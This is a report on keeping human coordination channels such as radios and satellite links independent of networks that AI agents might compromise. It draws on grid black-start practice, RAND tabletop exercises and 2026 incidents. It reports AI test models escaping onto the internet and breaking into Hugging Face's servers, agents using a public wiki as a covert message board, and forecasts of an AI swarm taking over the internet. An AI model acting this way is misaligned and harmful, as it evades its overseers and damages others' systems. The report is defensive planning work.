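# Keeping human coordination channels independent of AI-mediated infrastructure

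## What the problem is and the terms it needs

People responding to an emergency have to talk to each other. Engineers ask which machines to switch off, managers give or refuse permission, and ministries call companies and other governments. Most of this communication now runs over the internet, mobile networks and a handful of commercial email, chat and video services. A flood or fire can knock those services out. If an intruder gets into them, responders may be discussing their plans on a system the intruder controls. Independent coordination channels are the telephones, radios, satellite links and human messengers that an organisation keeps for when it can't use or trust those services.

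An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through software over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. If agents took control of the networks people use to reach each other, anyone trying to stop them would need channels that the agents could not cut, read or imitate. Most of the practical knowledge about such channels comes from two older fields, cyber attack response and electricity supply. In the latter, grid operators prepare for *black start*, the restart of a dead power system.

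### The basic terms

A *primary network* is what an organisation ordinarily uses to communicate, such as email, chat, video calls, and office and mobile telephones. In a small hospital, it would be the switchboard, email and the chat group on every nurse's phone. A *fallback channel* is one the organisation keeps in case the primary network fails or cannot be trusted. The same hospital might keep a set of handheld radios charging in the duty office.

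A channel is *out-of-band* if it does not depend on the network it replaces. An accountant who receives an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details can check it out-of-band by walking down the corridor to ask the colleague whose name is on it. Opening a second chat app on the same laptop would not count, because it relies on the same device, the same office connection and often the same login.

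Security teams already treat this as standard advice. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and the defences against them, recommends a separate path for any security incident and gives as examples secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines, satellite communications and dedicated emergency systems. Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on where the intruder is. A messaging app on a private phone qualifies if the intruder has entered only the company's own servers, but not if the intruder is inside the mobile operator or the firm that runs the app. MITRE describes a path independent of "the potentially compromised primary network infrastructure", which suits a single victim that can still trust the internet outside its own network. Uncontrolled AI agents inside telephone and cloud companies would make that wider internet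 untrustworthy too, so a planner has to write down which intruder each channel is supposed to withstand.

*AI-mediated infrastructure* means networks and services in which AI systems carry, route, filter, summarise or administer what people send each other. An office worker who reads an AI-written digest of forty emails is using it. A filter selected which emails reached her, the digest determines which points she sees, and an assistant may have drafted some of the replies. Because she no longer expects to see the original words, she would be unlikely to notice a changed or missing message if one of these systems came under hostile control.

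### Outage, interception, forgery and deliberate shutdown

A system is *compromised* when an intruder can read, alter, forge or block what passes through it. A fallback channel that protects against one of these can be useless against another.

In an outage, the network is down, whether or not an attacker caused it. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls a security company's faulty software update in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks, newsrooms and government offices around the world. Everyone affected knows about an outage within minutes. They can use any channel that still works, and it hardly matters who overhears. The difficulty is reaching enough people and then carrying enough traffic between them.

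Interception is harder to detect than an outage because the network keeps working normally. One technique in MITRE's catalogue is a forwarding rule that an intruder adds to a mailbox, which can send copies of the mail elsewhere without triggering an alarm. Somebody has to decide to abandon a service that appears to be fine and tell staff through another channel, or the intruder will learn of the move as soon as they do. The fallback channel must keep its contents secret. An encrypted app might do that well and still be useless in an outage.

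In forgery, the intruder sends messages as well as reading them. Staff might receive an instruction from the director's real account, written in the director's style. Encryption protects a message in transit but does not establish who wrote it, and a familiar voice on the telephone is weaker proof of identity than it used to be because software can now clone voices. MITRE advises staff to confirm password resets, payments and requests for access over a separate channel. During an effort to contain AI agents, the forgeries to fear would instead be messages such as a false order to reconnect a network or a false notice that the radios have failed and everyone should go back to email.

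An intruder can read messages for weeks, forge them for an hour and then cut the line. A channel that only has to survive an outage is by far the cheapest to provide, so it is tempting to plan only for outages.

The network may also be down because the responders switched it off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out what authorities might do once an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and sorts the containment measures into three classes:

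- Class 0 measures go no further than a single facility. Developers isolate a system or stop a data centre, and the public networks carry on.
- Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure. Authorities shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, disable autonomous robots, and divide or disconnect networks.
- Class 2 measures shut critical infrastructure down across the board, electricity included. Gruetzemacher expects the loss of medical care, food and water to affect billions of people, and reserves this class for imminent human disempowerment.

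Class 0 does not affect the responders' own communications. From Class 1 upwards, responders may cut the lines they are using to talk to each other, and Class 2 also disables any channel without its own power supply.

A deliberate shutdown can last longer than an ordinary outage, so a fallback channel built to work for only an afternoon would not be enough. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early would return everyone to the original danger. He considers permanently disconnecting networks the surest method, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose it.

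Warning time is less predictable. Officials who order a shutdown can hand out the radios first. But Gruetzemacher distinguishes *adversarial* loss of control, where an AI system works against the people containing it, from *accidental* loss of control, where many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. For accidents he proposes automatic circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, and he wants them to disconnect the network if they are damaged. A network could then go down with no human decision and no notice. A pure accident involves no adversary to eavesdrop or forge messages, so a plain working channel would be enough, but responders may not know at first which kind of loss of control they face.

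In a footnote to his paper, Gruetzemacher tentatively suggests that there may need to be protocols that default to a Class 2 shutdown, without further orders, if officials cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure. Under such a protocol, a failed telephone link could trigger the most destructive measure on the list, so a dependable fallback channel would help prevent a needless blackout. The whole scheme remains a proposal, and Gruetzemacher cites work at RAND, an American research organisation, which found that a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult.

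### What players asked for in RAND's exercises

RAND has also run a tabletop exercise on the problem, called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

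In the first turn, the players heard that a large cyber attack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way worldwide. Nobody told them who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

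Fifty people took part, counting each run's players separately:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
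| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

So about a third had government experience of the listed kinds, and more than half of those sat in the fourth run.

In all four runs, players recommended responses that would need large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. In one run, which Smith and colleagues do not identify, players pointed out that agents like those in the story would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. They reasoned that ordinary communication would therefore be unreliable and that an effective response would need a secure and trusted alternative. In their opening list of takeaways, Smith and colleagues write more loosely that "many participants" thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems. The specific argument about compromised telecommunications is reported from only one of the four runs, so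 citing it as a finding of all four would be inaccurate.

The silence of the other three groups is hard to interpret. They may have assumed that government networks would hold, but it seems at least as likely that the question never came up in a crowded two hours. If so, three groups of well-informed people planned a worldwide effort without asking how they would communicate. The exercises don't show which explanation is right, or how likely such an attack is, since the designers scripted the agents' spread. The players also never had to make a call on a real fallback channel.

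A back channel to China had wider support. Players in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China, and thought that setting up a line to Beijing beforehand would help both governments understand the threat and coordinate against it. They were asking for a diplomatic relationship, and Smith and colleagues don't specify a physical means for it. A back channel that ran over ordinary telephones or email would fail along with everything else.

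The line would also have to open while the cause of the crisis was still in doubt. In the first turn, players who suspected China spoke of an act of war and of moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was to blame, players wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible. Some people on each side would probably still suspect the other during the first calls, so proving who is speaking matters as much as having a working line.

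In every run, the players also doubted that the United States could deliberately carry out a wide shutdown of the machines at risk. They wanted a way to switch off selected systems, but noted that this would require reaching the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad, and getting their cooperation at short notice.

### How real the threat looks in late 2026

When RAND ran its exercise, AI agents loose on the internet were a hypothetical scenario. Then, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the episode unprecedented.

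*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases using basic methods. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board (Ortutay).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the most alarming conclusion in an essay of 12 September 2026, which called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes his reasoning as an extrapolation from the Hugging Face intrusion to a similar but more capable swarm. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes his forecast that within six to twelve months, agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet"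 (a network of hijacked computers under common control). Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Many security specialists rejected it within days, partly because of the hardware the models need. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Tait gives Anthropic's best models "zero chance" of copying themselves out and running in the wild, because they need machines that exist essentially only in data centres. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made the same point to Ortutay.

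Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told her that an AI system could get round this by renting computing power from a cloud provider, and that the people paying might not know the system was there. It would still be in a data centre, where somebody could shut it down, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would notice in time. Gruetzemacher also allows for swarms of much weaker agents spread over consumer devices, and Tait's objection applies less strongly to those.

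Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses other people's machines, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and an attacker who uses a freely downloadable model instead has to pay for the computing.

Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify objects that the internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies, with no single thing to seize. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The 2024 outage partly supports his argument, since one supplier's bad update caused global disruption, although it gave nobody control.

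Other critics say the forecast is poorly argued. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called it "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape the police. The Hugging Face intrusion may also be a poor guide to ordinary conditions because, according to Sabin, OpenAI had turned off safety classifiers for that test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, regards the intrusion as a case of negligence, and Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents did what their training had rewarded. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents had rebelled, but they are less reassuring about the risk, since a company's negligence can also put agents on a network.

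Most of these objections are to the word "entire". Dhamani thinks it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean operationally. For someone planning a fallback channel, it can mean just that one organisation or region can no longer rely on its primary network. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the firm Calif built with the help of AI models. It could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat, open private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without a click. An attacker with such a worm could intercept messages, and could easily go on to forge them, on the sort of app that many people would turn to if their office email failed.

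An outage does not require malice. O'Neil (2026), in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, argues that error-prone agents could bring the internet down without planning to seize anything. She is scornful of the usual doomsday stories, but her argument still supports keeping radios as a backup.

British officials grew more worried during 2026. In November, the NCSC said in *Cyber chief* (2026) that it expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In December, it extended that concern to all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, told an audience in Doha to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber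 disruption ahead* (2026).

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since then, but Alexander Martin found that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. The fixes may be part of the reason, or the attackers may not have caught up yet.

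## How grid operators restart a dead power system, and which lessons transfer

Large power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems normally draw it from the grid, so after a total shutdown most stations cannot restart until they receive power from elsewhere. Grid operators therefore keep a few generators that can start on their own, and plan in advance how to spread power from them to the rest of the system. People in several companies have to talk each other through the restart, often while the public telephone networks are failing for lack of power.

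### From one generator to a whole grid

In North America, a *reliability coordinator* oversees the grid across a wide region. *Transmission operators* run the high-voltage lines within it, generator operators run the power stations, and distribution companies deliver electricity to homes and businesses. Europe divides the work in a similar way. A 2017 study by FERC, the US federal regulator of interstate power transmission, describes how eight utilities and other grid organisations would restart their systems. Their plans differ in detail but follow roughly this order:

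1. The transmission operator finds out what still works. Its control room calls the power stations, the neighbouring transmission operators and the reliability coordinator, who has to approve the restart strategy.
2. A self-starting generator starts up. It may be a hydroelectric plant, which needs little more than a battery and water behind a dam, or a gas turbine with a diesel engine to turn it. The control room calls the plant and tells the crew to begin. At one utility, the crew will start the machine unprompted if the call is late, but will not connect it to the grid until the transmission operator gives the order.
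3. Switching staff open a route to the next power station. Engineers call this a *cranking path*, which a 2016 review by FERC defines as a part of the grid that operators can isolate and then energise to start another generator. The control room gives instructions to staff at substations along the route and hears back what voltage they see. It also talks to the crew at the far end, who must be ready to take the power.
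4. Operators connect customers in small blocks. For each block, the control room has to agree the size and the moment with the power station, the substation staff and the distribution company, which knows which customers it can switch on.
5. Several islands of live grid grow separately. In each, one generator holds the frequency steady, and its crew reports the reading to the control room by voice. If one island fails, the others keep running.
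6. Staff join the islands. The voltage, the frequency and the timing of the alternating current must match on both sides before anyone closes the switch, or a surge can damage equipment and bring both islands down. Specially trained staff do this at substations chosen beforehand. They talk to the control room, which asks the power stations to speed up or slow down slightly. If the join crosses into a neighbour's area, that operator and the reliability coordinator have to be on the line too.
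7. The transmission operator hands control back to the *balancing authority*, the body that matches generation to demand in normal times.

Customers have to come back slowly because a small island has little energy stored in its spinning machines. If demand jumps by ΔP, the frequency starts to fall, in hertz per second, at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their spinning mass alone could supply that capacity. On a 50-hertz grid with a single 100-megawatt generator and an H of 4 seconds, switching on 10 megawatts of demand makes the frequency start falling at 0.625 hertz per second. In Spain, automatic protection disconnects its last block of customers at 48 hertz, according to the Spanish government's 2025 report on that year's blackout. The single-generator grid would reach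 that frequency in about three seconds unless the generator quickly raised its output. On a grid a hundred times larger with the same H, the frequency would start falling only a hundredth as fast.

Long, lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, so operators need to reconnect some customers early to steady the system.

### What the North American rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the continent's grid. The standards in force in 2026 include COM-001-3, which covers voice links, and EOP-005-3, which covers restoration plans.

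COM-001-3 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to ensure their staff can talk to each other and to their neighbours. Transmission operators and balancing authorities must also be able to talk to power stations and distribution companies. The standard also requires internal links, including those between a control centre and its field staff. All three kinds of organisation must designate an alternative link that does not use the same infrastructure as the everyday one. This nearly meets the definition of out-of-band, but two links that use different media can still share a supplier or a power feed.

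The standard requires a transmission operator to designate an alternative link to its coordinator, the balancing authority and neighbouring transmission operators, but not to power stations or distribution companies. The requirement therefore does not cover the call telling the first generator to start. All eight organisations in the 2017 study nevertheless had satellite or other wireless links to their self-starting plants.

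EOP-005-3 requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan that its reliability coordinator has approved. The plan has to cover:

- the self-starting generators, with their location, type and output
- the cranking paths and the first switching steps
- the limits within which voltage and frequency must stay
- the supply of outside power to nuclear plants
- the customers and equipment to reconnect first in order to steady the system
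- the procedures for joining restored areas to each other and to neighbouring grids
- the return of control to the balancing authority.

Transmission operators must keep the current restart plan in both their main and backup control rooms. Owners of self-starting plants need written start-up procedures and a written agreement with the transmission operator. The plan applies until operators can choose which customers to reconnect next without first considering voltage and frequency. Emergency communication plans rarely define the end of an emergency this clearly, though people relying on radios will want to know when it is over.

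### Restarting without remote control

Grid operators normally monitor and control distant equipment through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). FERC's 2016 review recommended a study of what would happen if a blackout also took down SCADA. The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 had just made the question urgent.

FERC and NERC staff began the study in autumn 2016. They looked for organisations with large responsibilities and experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, and all eight that they approached volunteered. The team read their plans and procedures, visited each of them and asked how they would cope with five kinds of failure:

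- some substations stop reporting
- many substations stop reporting because their batteries ran down before the restart began
- the whole SCADA system, or the software that analyses its data, is down
- control centres can no longer exchange data
- a generator needed for the restart loses its own control system.

All eight utilities said they could still carry out their plans, but more slowly. Neither their self-starting generators nor the equipment for joining islands needs SCADA. Staff would drive to the substations, read the instruments and call in the figures. In the control room, some utilities would use "pinners", who mark the state of each line with coloured pins on a paper diagram. One has a "communicator" to sort the incoming reports so operators can concentrate on the restart.

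This takes a lot of people. Utilities would call in maintenance and construction crews to read instruments, and one utility found in training that these crews would need refresher courses. Most expected their staff to have trouble getting through traffic, and one arranged helicopters. Field crews generally work 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency, at substations that often have no food, water or toilets. The hotels that utilities would normally book for them may not have power either.

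It also puts more traffic on the voice links. The utilities worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that too many people would use satellite phones at once. They preferred equipment they controlled, and those with field crews owned the crews' backup radio systems. But most relied on outside companies for the systems that send alerts to all staff at once, which they considered especially important at the start of a blackout.

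Substation batteries may run out before the grid is restored. They typically last at least eight hours, but all eight organisations thought a full restoration could take more than a day, even with SCADA working. Some of the organisations have installed permanent generators at the substations on their restart routes. One pointed out that an emergency fuel contract is of little use if the depot has no power to fill the delivery truck or open the garage door.

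FERC recommended that utilities check whether their backup voice systems could carry the heavier traffic of a restart without SCADA, and practise using them. It also recommended planning for extra field and control room staff, including their food, shelter and transport, and arranging backup power that would outlast the batteries at critical sites. Its other recommendations included analysis software that works without SCADA and training for losing SCADA. FERC also considered it good practice to try channels in a fixed order, such as landline, then radio, then satellite phone.

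The utilities also said that if an attack had disabled SCADA and nobody knew whether the attacker was gone, they might keep restored areas running as separate islands, since joining them too early could black out the whole region again. They would have to accept a weaker grid for longer. This part of the study is the closest to the problem of compromised communications.

The finding that all eight could manage rests on their own plans and accounts. The team reviewed drill results where they existed, but did not stage a blackout. It had also sought organisations it considered competent, so the average utility may be less well prepared. Because the team promised anonymity, outsiders can't compare the claims with what a particular utility did in a later blackout.

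### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed after a rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. The Spanish government's investigators found no sign that a cyber attack had caused the collapse. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published a preliminary timeline of the restart within two weeks, and the Spanish government's report added a more detailed chronology. All times are in Spanish local time.

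| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grids of Spain and Portugal collapse |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers, using 31 megawatts, get power through a transformer at Irún |
| About 14:34 | Operators restart the southern island after losing the Moroccan supply |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants confirm that they have outside power |
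| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants start on their own after failed attempts |
| 17:49 | The Duero and Basque islands join |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal |
| 19:32 to 19:53 | The southern, central and Catalan islands join the rest |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

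Customers can still be without power after the transmission grid is live. Half of Spain's demand was back by 22:30 or 23:32 (the Spanish report gives both times), hours after the large electrical islands had been connected.

Spain restarted its grid first with power from France and Morocco and then with its self-starting plants, while Portugal began with two self-starting plants and got help from Spain later (Gouverneur, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, 2025). Portugal's first successful start took more than three and a half hours. In Spain, self-starting attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, so those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of ENTSO-E's final report of March 2026. Several of the plants were legally required to start by themselves.

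Communications failed in places too. Some distribution companies could not switch their substations remotely even after power had returned, so they had to send crews. The Spanish government's report says that control centres had difficulty reaching those crews, and that at least once the national operator's control centre had difficulty reaching a distribution company's control centre. The companies eventually fixed the faults, which had delayed the restart.

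Power Magazine reports that voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators while those of the transmission operators kept working, so some of the people the operators needed to call had no working telephone. North America's COM-001-3 would permit much the same imbalance, because it does not require an alternative link to distribution companies or generators.

ENTSO-E's expert panel recommended that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of voice and data communication that does not depend on public networks. That would have covered this blackout, which lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, but it might not cover a deliberate shutdown that lasts until authorities are sure a threat has gone. The recommendation is also voluntary. None of these accounts estimates how long the telephone trouble delayed the restart, which failed generators and unstable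 islands also slowed. The blackout is therefore better evidence of where voice links fail than of how much delay those failures cause.

### A disputed case from Chile

Chile lost its whole grid at 15:16 on 25 February 2025. The official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), puts the disconnected demand at 11,066 megawatts. The blackout tested in practice the claim that operators can manage without SCADA, and the people involved disagree about the result.

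Backup power failed at the main control building of Transelec, a transmission company. Transelec (2025) told the national grid coordinator in a letter that the batteries could not keep SCADA running and that a control fault stopped the emergency generator from starting automatically. The direct telephone lines to other control centres ran from the same building and also went dead. Staff started the generator by hand four minutes later, but the lines worked only intermittently until 17:55. Staff could not restart SCADA at the company's backup control centre and had to contact the SCADA manufacturer in the United States. SCADA was back at 17:39.

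Transelec says that it stayed in touch throughout by mobile and satellite phone, that crews already in the field operated substations by hand, and that the failures did not delay the return of power. But Velar (2025), speaking for the coordinator in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, says that "one of the largest transmission companies", a description that fits Transelec, lost SCADA for three hours and that this slowed the recovery. He adds that several self-starting plants failed to synchronise with the grid.

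Chile's electricity regulator has brought charges against both the coordinator and eight power companies over the blackout, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*, so both sides have a reason to defend their accounts. Both could plausibly be partly right, since crews can switch substations by telephone and still be slower than a working SCADA system. There is less doubt about the building. An audit commissioned by the coordinator concluded that the required tests would have revealed the possible weaknesses in the building's power supply.

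### The attack on Ukraine in December 2015

In Iberia and Chile, nobody was trying to prevent the restart. In Ukraine, on 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional distribution companies and remotely switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The most widely used account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published in 2016 by the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

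The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months and had stolen the passwords staff used to log in remotely. After opening the switches, they wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the operators could not simply reverse the commands. They also tampered with backup power supplies. Meanwhile, automated calls jammed a customer call centre and kept people from reporting outages.

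The companies sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and power was back within a few hours. The national transmission grid was still live, so the crews only had to reconnect customers to it rather than perform a black start. The companies still had staff and equipment suited to working by hand, which helped. Restoring remote control took much longer, and the companies kept running their networks with reduced automation.

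The telephone attack hit the customer line, and nothing in the SANS account indicates that the companies lost contact with their own crews. But customer reports help a distribution company find out where the power is off, and they matter more when operators can't trust their screens. An attacker can make a number useless without breaking into the telephone network, so a fallback number is vulnerable in the same way if it appears on a public website or in an email system the intruder has already read.

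### How far the comparison holds

A self-starting generator only needs enough power to start the next power station. Similarly, the first fallback channel only needs to connect the people who must authorise and carry out the next step. It can be slow and carry very little, provided it does not depend on anything the intruder controls. In Iberia and Chile, several self-starting plants failed when operators called on them, which suggests having more than one such channel.

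Operators also decide beforehand the order in which to restore power, so nobody has to negotiate during a blackout whether a nuclear plant should come before a shopping district. Responders could likewise decide in advance which offices get the first radios and which links to restore first. Otherwise they will be arguing about it over a channel that can carry only one conversation at a time.

Local staff need clearly limited authority to act when they cannot reach anyone. The crew that starts its generator without waiting for a call is a good model. It may prepare the machine but not connect it, because a mistaken connection can undo everyone's work, while a mistake in preparation does little harm. A duty officer could likewise have standing permission to switch on a radio, listen and gather staff, but not to reconnect an office to the ordinary network.

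The practice of joining islands only after checks carries over less easily. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a live island, so staff can monitor the whole island with one instrument at the power station. If they join two islands that are out of sync, they find out within seconds. No comparable instrument shows whether an intruder can read the messages on a network, so responders could connect a clean system to a compromised one and notice nothing for weeks.

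A bigger island is steadier, as the frequency formula shows, so grid operators have a strong reason to keep joining islands together. Adding a person or device to a fallback network makes it more useful but also gives an intruder another way in. Planners may want to stop well short of restoring the whole network, and to keep some groups separate until the danger has passed, as the utilities in the 2017 study would do after an unexplained attack.

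Spain could also get help from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. If AI agents had spread through networks in many countries, as in RAND's exercise, a country might have no neighbour whose systems it could safely use. Recovery might then begin more as it did in Portugal, which spent the afternoon trying to restart its grid from two plants and failed several times.

The biggest difference between an ordinary blackout and an AI emergency is that in a blackout no adversary is listening to the engineers' plans or sending them false instructions. Engineers in Ukraine did face an adversary, but crews could still go to a substation and see whether a switch was open. Nobody has yet had to restart a national grid while unsure whether to trust the voices on the telephone. Operators might have to do so if authorities shut off the electricity to stop an AI system, the most drastic of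 Gruetzemacher's measures.

Grid engineers have some protection against forged orders. If a forger phones a substation and orders the engineer on duty to join two islands that are out of step, the instruments beside the switch show the mismatch, so she can refuse. An official who receives a forged order to go back to email has no such instrument to check.

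## Planning who must reach whom, and when to switch channels

A grid operator's restoration plan specifies in advance who calls whom and in what order. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a similarly detailed plan, prepared before any crisis, for responding to an attack by AI agents. The players thought the United States had neither done the thinking for such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. Planning for communications can start with decisions and leave equipment for later, because a planner cannot judge whether a satellite phone would be good enough without knowing who has to tell whom what, and how quickly.

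### The coordination list

A planner can draw up the list in four steps:

1. List the decisions that cannot wait until the primary network is back. British guidance from July 2026 tells attacked organisations to aim first for "minimum viable operations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. Decisions that don't affect that minimum can usually stay off the list.
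2. Name the post that makes each decision, and a deputy. People change jobs too often for their names to go here, so those belong on a separate contact sheet.
3. Write down the fewest messages each decision needs. If losing a message would change nobody's actions, cross it out.
4. Set the longest tolerable delay, which is the time until serious harm minus the time the action itself takes.

If a hospital's generator has fuel for 24 hours and its supplier needs 18 hours to deliver, the hospital has six hours to get its request through. A careful planner would record the limit as four hours to leave a margin for delays.

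Suppose that AI agents have got into a country's networks and twelve organisations have to work together against them: a national response desk, two AI developers, three data-centre operators, a grid control centre, two telecom operators, a water utility, a hospital and a broadcaster. Their list might begin like this, with delays invented for illustration:

| Decision | Who makes it | Messages that must get through | Longest tolerable delay |
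|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an AI system | Duty officer at the developer or data centre, at the desk's request | Order, confirmation | 10 minutes |
| Disconnect a data centre from the grid | Data-centre operator, with the grid control centre's agreement | Warning, agreement | 10 minutes |
| Divide or cut a public network | Telecom operator, on a lawful order | Warning to everyone, order, confirmation | 30 minutes |
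| Tell the public what to do | The desk | Text for the broadcaster, confirmation | 1 hour |
| Send fuel to the hospital or water utility | The desk | Request, answer | 4 hours |
| Return to the primary network | Head of the desk and one other named official | Order, eleven confirmations | 1 day |

The grid control centre has to agree to the disconnection because a large data centre that drops off without warning upsets the balance between generation and demand.

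*The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of powers to halt AI systems, shows that these powers vary. Under one instrument it covers, a minister can ask developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 contain no binding provision for halting a system. The planner therefore has to find out who can legally give each order and make sure that person is reachable. Where no one has that power, the desk can only ask companies to halt their systems, and it needs their agreement beforehand.

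The desk also needs information that only the developers have. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in the exercises depended on what the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. It would help to agree on a form for the developer's first report, covering which system is involved, where it is running, what it can reach, and whether the developer can still stop it.

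The checklist in the 2012 incident guide from NIST, the US standards agency, is still useful for writing a contact sheet. The guide, reproduced in Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*, recommends listing primary and backup contacts, with instructions for verifying each one's identity. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), leaves out most such detail on the grounds that it changes too often for a single document.

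Both the list and the contact sheet should be on paper. Gemma Moore, co-founder of Cyberis, told SC Media UK that an attack can cut a business off from all its workstations and any plans stored online. Paper also keeps both documents from an intruder who is reading the shared drive.

### How many links, and how many messages

If each of n organisations prepares to reach every other, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, or 66 for the twelve. For each link, both organisations must have compatible equipment, know whom to ask for, be able to prove who they are, and have tested the connection.

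With the desk as a hub, the other eleven organisations need only one link each. If the desk failed, they would all be cut off from one another, so a standby hub needs its own links to the remaining ten, for a total of 21. A network of n organisations with a hub and a standby needs 2n − 3 links. Thirty organisations would need 57, compared with 435 if every pair were linked directly.

The grid control centre is a sensible standby because it has staff day and night, and the data-centre operators have to be able to reach it anyway. But it would be at its busiest in a blackout, so it would need someone whose only job was to relay messages.

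Another weakness of a hub is that anyone who can imitate the desk can give orders to eleven organisations at once. A few extra links let people check an odd order with someone else. For instance, adding a link between the two AI developers would bring the total to 22.

Now suppose the twelve share one voice circuit, such as a single radio frequency, on which only one person can speak at a time. If a message and its read-back take two minutes, 30 messages fit in an hour. Every hour, each of the other eleven has two reports for the desk, and the desk has one order for each of them. That makes 33 messages, or 66 minutes of talking, so three messages go unsent every hour. After ten hours, 30 are waiting and the desk is an hour behind events.

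Delays become a problem well before the circuit is full. If messages come up at random times and each takes s minutes, the average wait is

ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the hour in which the circuit is busy. At 12 messages an hour, the wait averages 40 seconds. It is just under three minutes at 22 messages and nine minutes at 27. At 27 messages an hour, an order to stop an AI system and the confirmation would take 22 minutes on average, more than twice the tolerable delay.

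The desk has several ways to cut the load:

| Arrangement | Messages per hour | Minutes of talking |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports and a separate order for each organisation | 33 | 66 |
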